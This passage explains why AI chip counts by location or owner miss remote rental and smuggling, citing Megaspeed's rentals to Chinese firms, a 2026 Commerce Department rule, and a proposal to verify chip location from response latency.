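Remote rental leaves no gap in the balance, because the chips never move. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A count by location would assign those chips to Southeast Asia and a count by owner to a Singaporean company, even though Chinese companies used them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

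Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). American developers also commonly rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so even a perfect list of owners would reveal little about how much computing power either company can use.

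Production figures don't show where a chip is or what it computes. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) proposes separate checks for a chip's location, its user and its purpose. To check location, for example, a trusted server can measure how quickly a chip responds, since a signal takes longer to arrive from farther away. This method is cheap, but it reveals little while a chip is in a truck or a warehouse, so inspectors would still need shipping records to follow the chip from the factory to the data centre.
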